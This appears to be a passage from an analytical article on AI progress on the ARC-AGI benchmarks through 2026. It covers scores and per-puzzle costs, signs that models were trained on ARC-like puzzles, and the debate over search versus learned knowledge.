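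Token counts are still only a rough measure of computing, especially if OpenAI runs parallel attempts for its "pro" models without billing for them. But the standard GPT-5.2 scored 86.2 percent, about one puzzle short of o3-preview, so OpenAI no longer needed any extra computing the Pro version might use to roughly match the December 2024 result.

### From 3 to 96 percent on ARC-AGI-2

The released o3 scored 3 percent at medium effort in April 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 percent late that year, at $2.20 per puzzle, and GPT-5.2 reached 52.9 percent in December. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

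The gap between the two tests shrank along the way:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% | 50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 53% | 33 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 92% | 72% | 20 points |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 85% | 11 points |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argued in March 2026 that commercial models had narrowed this gap only by spending far more, and asked whether the field was "merely masking it with scale". Deep Think did cost $13.62 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but Opus 4.8 on high effort cost $2.74, less than three times the $1.04 it cost on ARC-AGI-1.

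The cost of a high score also fell on ARC-AGI-2, though by less than it had for o3's score. In late 2025 ARC Prize tested a system from Poetiq, a company that builds software around other companies' models. The software has a model propose a solution, checks it, and sends it back for revision. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Within a year, Opus 4.8 on low effort scored 62 percent for $1.68 per puzzle without Poetiq's software. Customers could have paid either price, so this 18-fold fall is better evidence of a trend than the 390-fold one.

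Entries in the ARC Prize competition have caught up too. They run offline, a requirement that kept o3-preview out in 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 percent. The best score a year earlier was 24 percent. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

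ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Frontier models scored under 1 percent at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gave GPT-5.5 0.43 percent that spring. By November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 100 percent on an adapted setup that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for those two changes in July. The benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the previous Astra model, on the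 adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

### Signs of ARC puzzles in later models

Training on ARC-like puzzles could explain some of this progress, and ARC Prize has found evidence that at least one later model is familiar with the test. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed this line in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's standard display shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but ARC Prize's prompt contains only grids of digits and doesn't mention ARC or any colours. Gemini must therefore have recognised the format and supplied the colour code from memory.

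*ARC Prize 2025* takes this as a strong sign that ARC data are well represented in the model. It calls the result a new kind of overfitting, which ordinarily means learning the training examples so closely that performance drops on new ones. Hidden puzzles protect a test against a model that has memorized answers, but much less against one that can adapt what it learned from public puzzles that closely resemble them. ARC Prize thinks this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but can't tell whether the developers intended it or how much it adds to the scores.

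One line about colours is fairly weak evidence on that last point. A model could pick up the colour code from a few web pages about ARC without being trained on the puzzles, and a model trained on a hundred thousand of them might never mention a colour.

Small specialist systems give a better idea of how much practice can do. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Its only training data was ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles but not their test answers. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation set, and the whole run cost 67 cents. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set.

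That network was trained only on coloured grids, so its 44 percent must come from ARC training and its design. It scored only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which seems to require much more training material. The leading 2025 competition teams used hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles and scored 24 percent or less, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. A large company could easily generate that many, but there is no public record of what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained their models on.

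GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score when Beger and colleagues replaced the usual digits with symbols, so familiarity with the digits can't be the main explanation. Practice could still have taught the model ideas that work with any symbols, such as filling an enclosed area or continuing a diagonal. To detect this, researchers would need puzzles built on ideas missing from the public sets.

### Brute force after the fall in cost

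o3-preview used at least 69 times as many billed tokens as GPT-5.2 Pro, so a high ARC-AGI-1 score very probably does not require trying enormous numbers of solutions, unless most of GPT-5.2 Pro's work was not billed. If it did, later models would have needed about as many trials as o3-preview, and only cheaper computing could have lowered the cost.

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, or about 70 words, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. ARC Prize notes that models set to reason longer write more even when the puzzle doesn't require it. Some of the 56,000 tokens in an average o3-preview attempt may also have been unnecessary. The puzzle is public, so Gemini 3 Pro might have remembered it, but Deep Think apparently either didn't remember it or didn't rely on memory.

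This is stronger evidence about the test than about o3-preview. Later models could have learned to recognise at once what an earlier model had to find by trial. The trials may also have been done during training, which the cost per puzzle leaves out. A critic could fairly call this brute force done in advance, but it would still differ from the mass trial that Pfister and Jud described, because the model has to apply what it learned to a hidden puzzle without repeating the search.

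A low price doesn't rule out search either. Case and Danger present AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The program has no neural network and uses evolutionary search to find rules. It repeatedly alters candidate programs and favours short ones that fit the examples, while hand-made pattern detectors guide the search. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, or nearly 29,000 puzzles for a dollar. The brute-force program that won in 2020 had scored 1.6 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set.

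AlexNot is very cheap because it runs for only 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its search is guided, so it isn't brute force in the narrow sense, but it scored far below the commercial models. Nobody has reported a search without learned knowledge that comes near 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at any price. The fall in cost therefore supports the view that the commercial models' scores came mostly from learned knowledge, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge is general or comes from practice on similar puzzles.

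### Chollet's view in 2026

Chollet has become more specific about what reasoning models can do. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In *ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, he and his co-authors still credit such models with some fluid intelligence and compare the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning to that of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But they now say the models adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know, and only if their training covered the broader subject.

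They argue that a model can work out an unfamiliar grid puzzle because it has seen a lot of material about grid puzzles, and that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. They wanted new ideas for separating reasoning from knowledge in machines. They thought closing the remaining accuracy gap on the first two tests was mainly a matter of engineering, but that matching human efficiency would take new science.

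The year's results count against that second forecast. Opus 4.8 now solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for less than a person would charge, although a person's brain uses far less energy. ARC Prize had also expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than AI models, but in September it acknowledged that Astra had overtaken people on ARC-AGI-3.

In a post that month, quoted in a forum discussion, Chollet said progress had come about twice as fast as he expected. When ARC Prize launched the games, he had predicted that a frontier model would master them in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". He didn't say how much OpenAI had targeted them, so the question about o3's practice on ARC puzzles also applies to Astra.

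Gary Marcus, who had criticised the presentation of o3, was more impressed by Astra. Astra's notes during the games record objects and rules in a compact code. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) saw this as vindication of his long campaign for AI that builds explicit models of the world. He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability is, and he doubted it would carry over fully to open-ended tasks.

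ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas, according to Faisal. Most people find that hard too, so it isn't clear how the test will fit Chollet's December 2024 standard of looking for tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.
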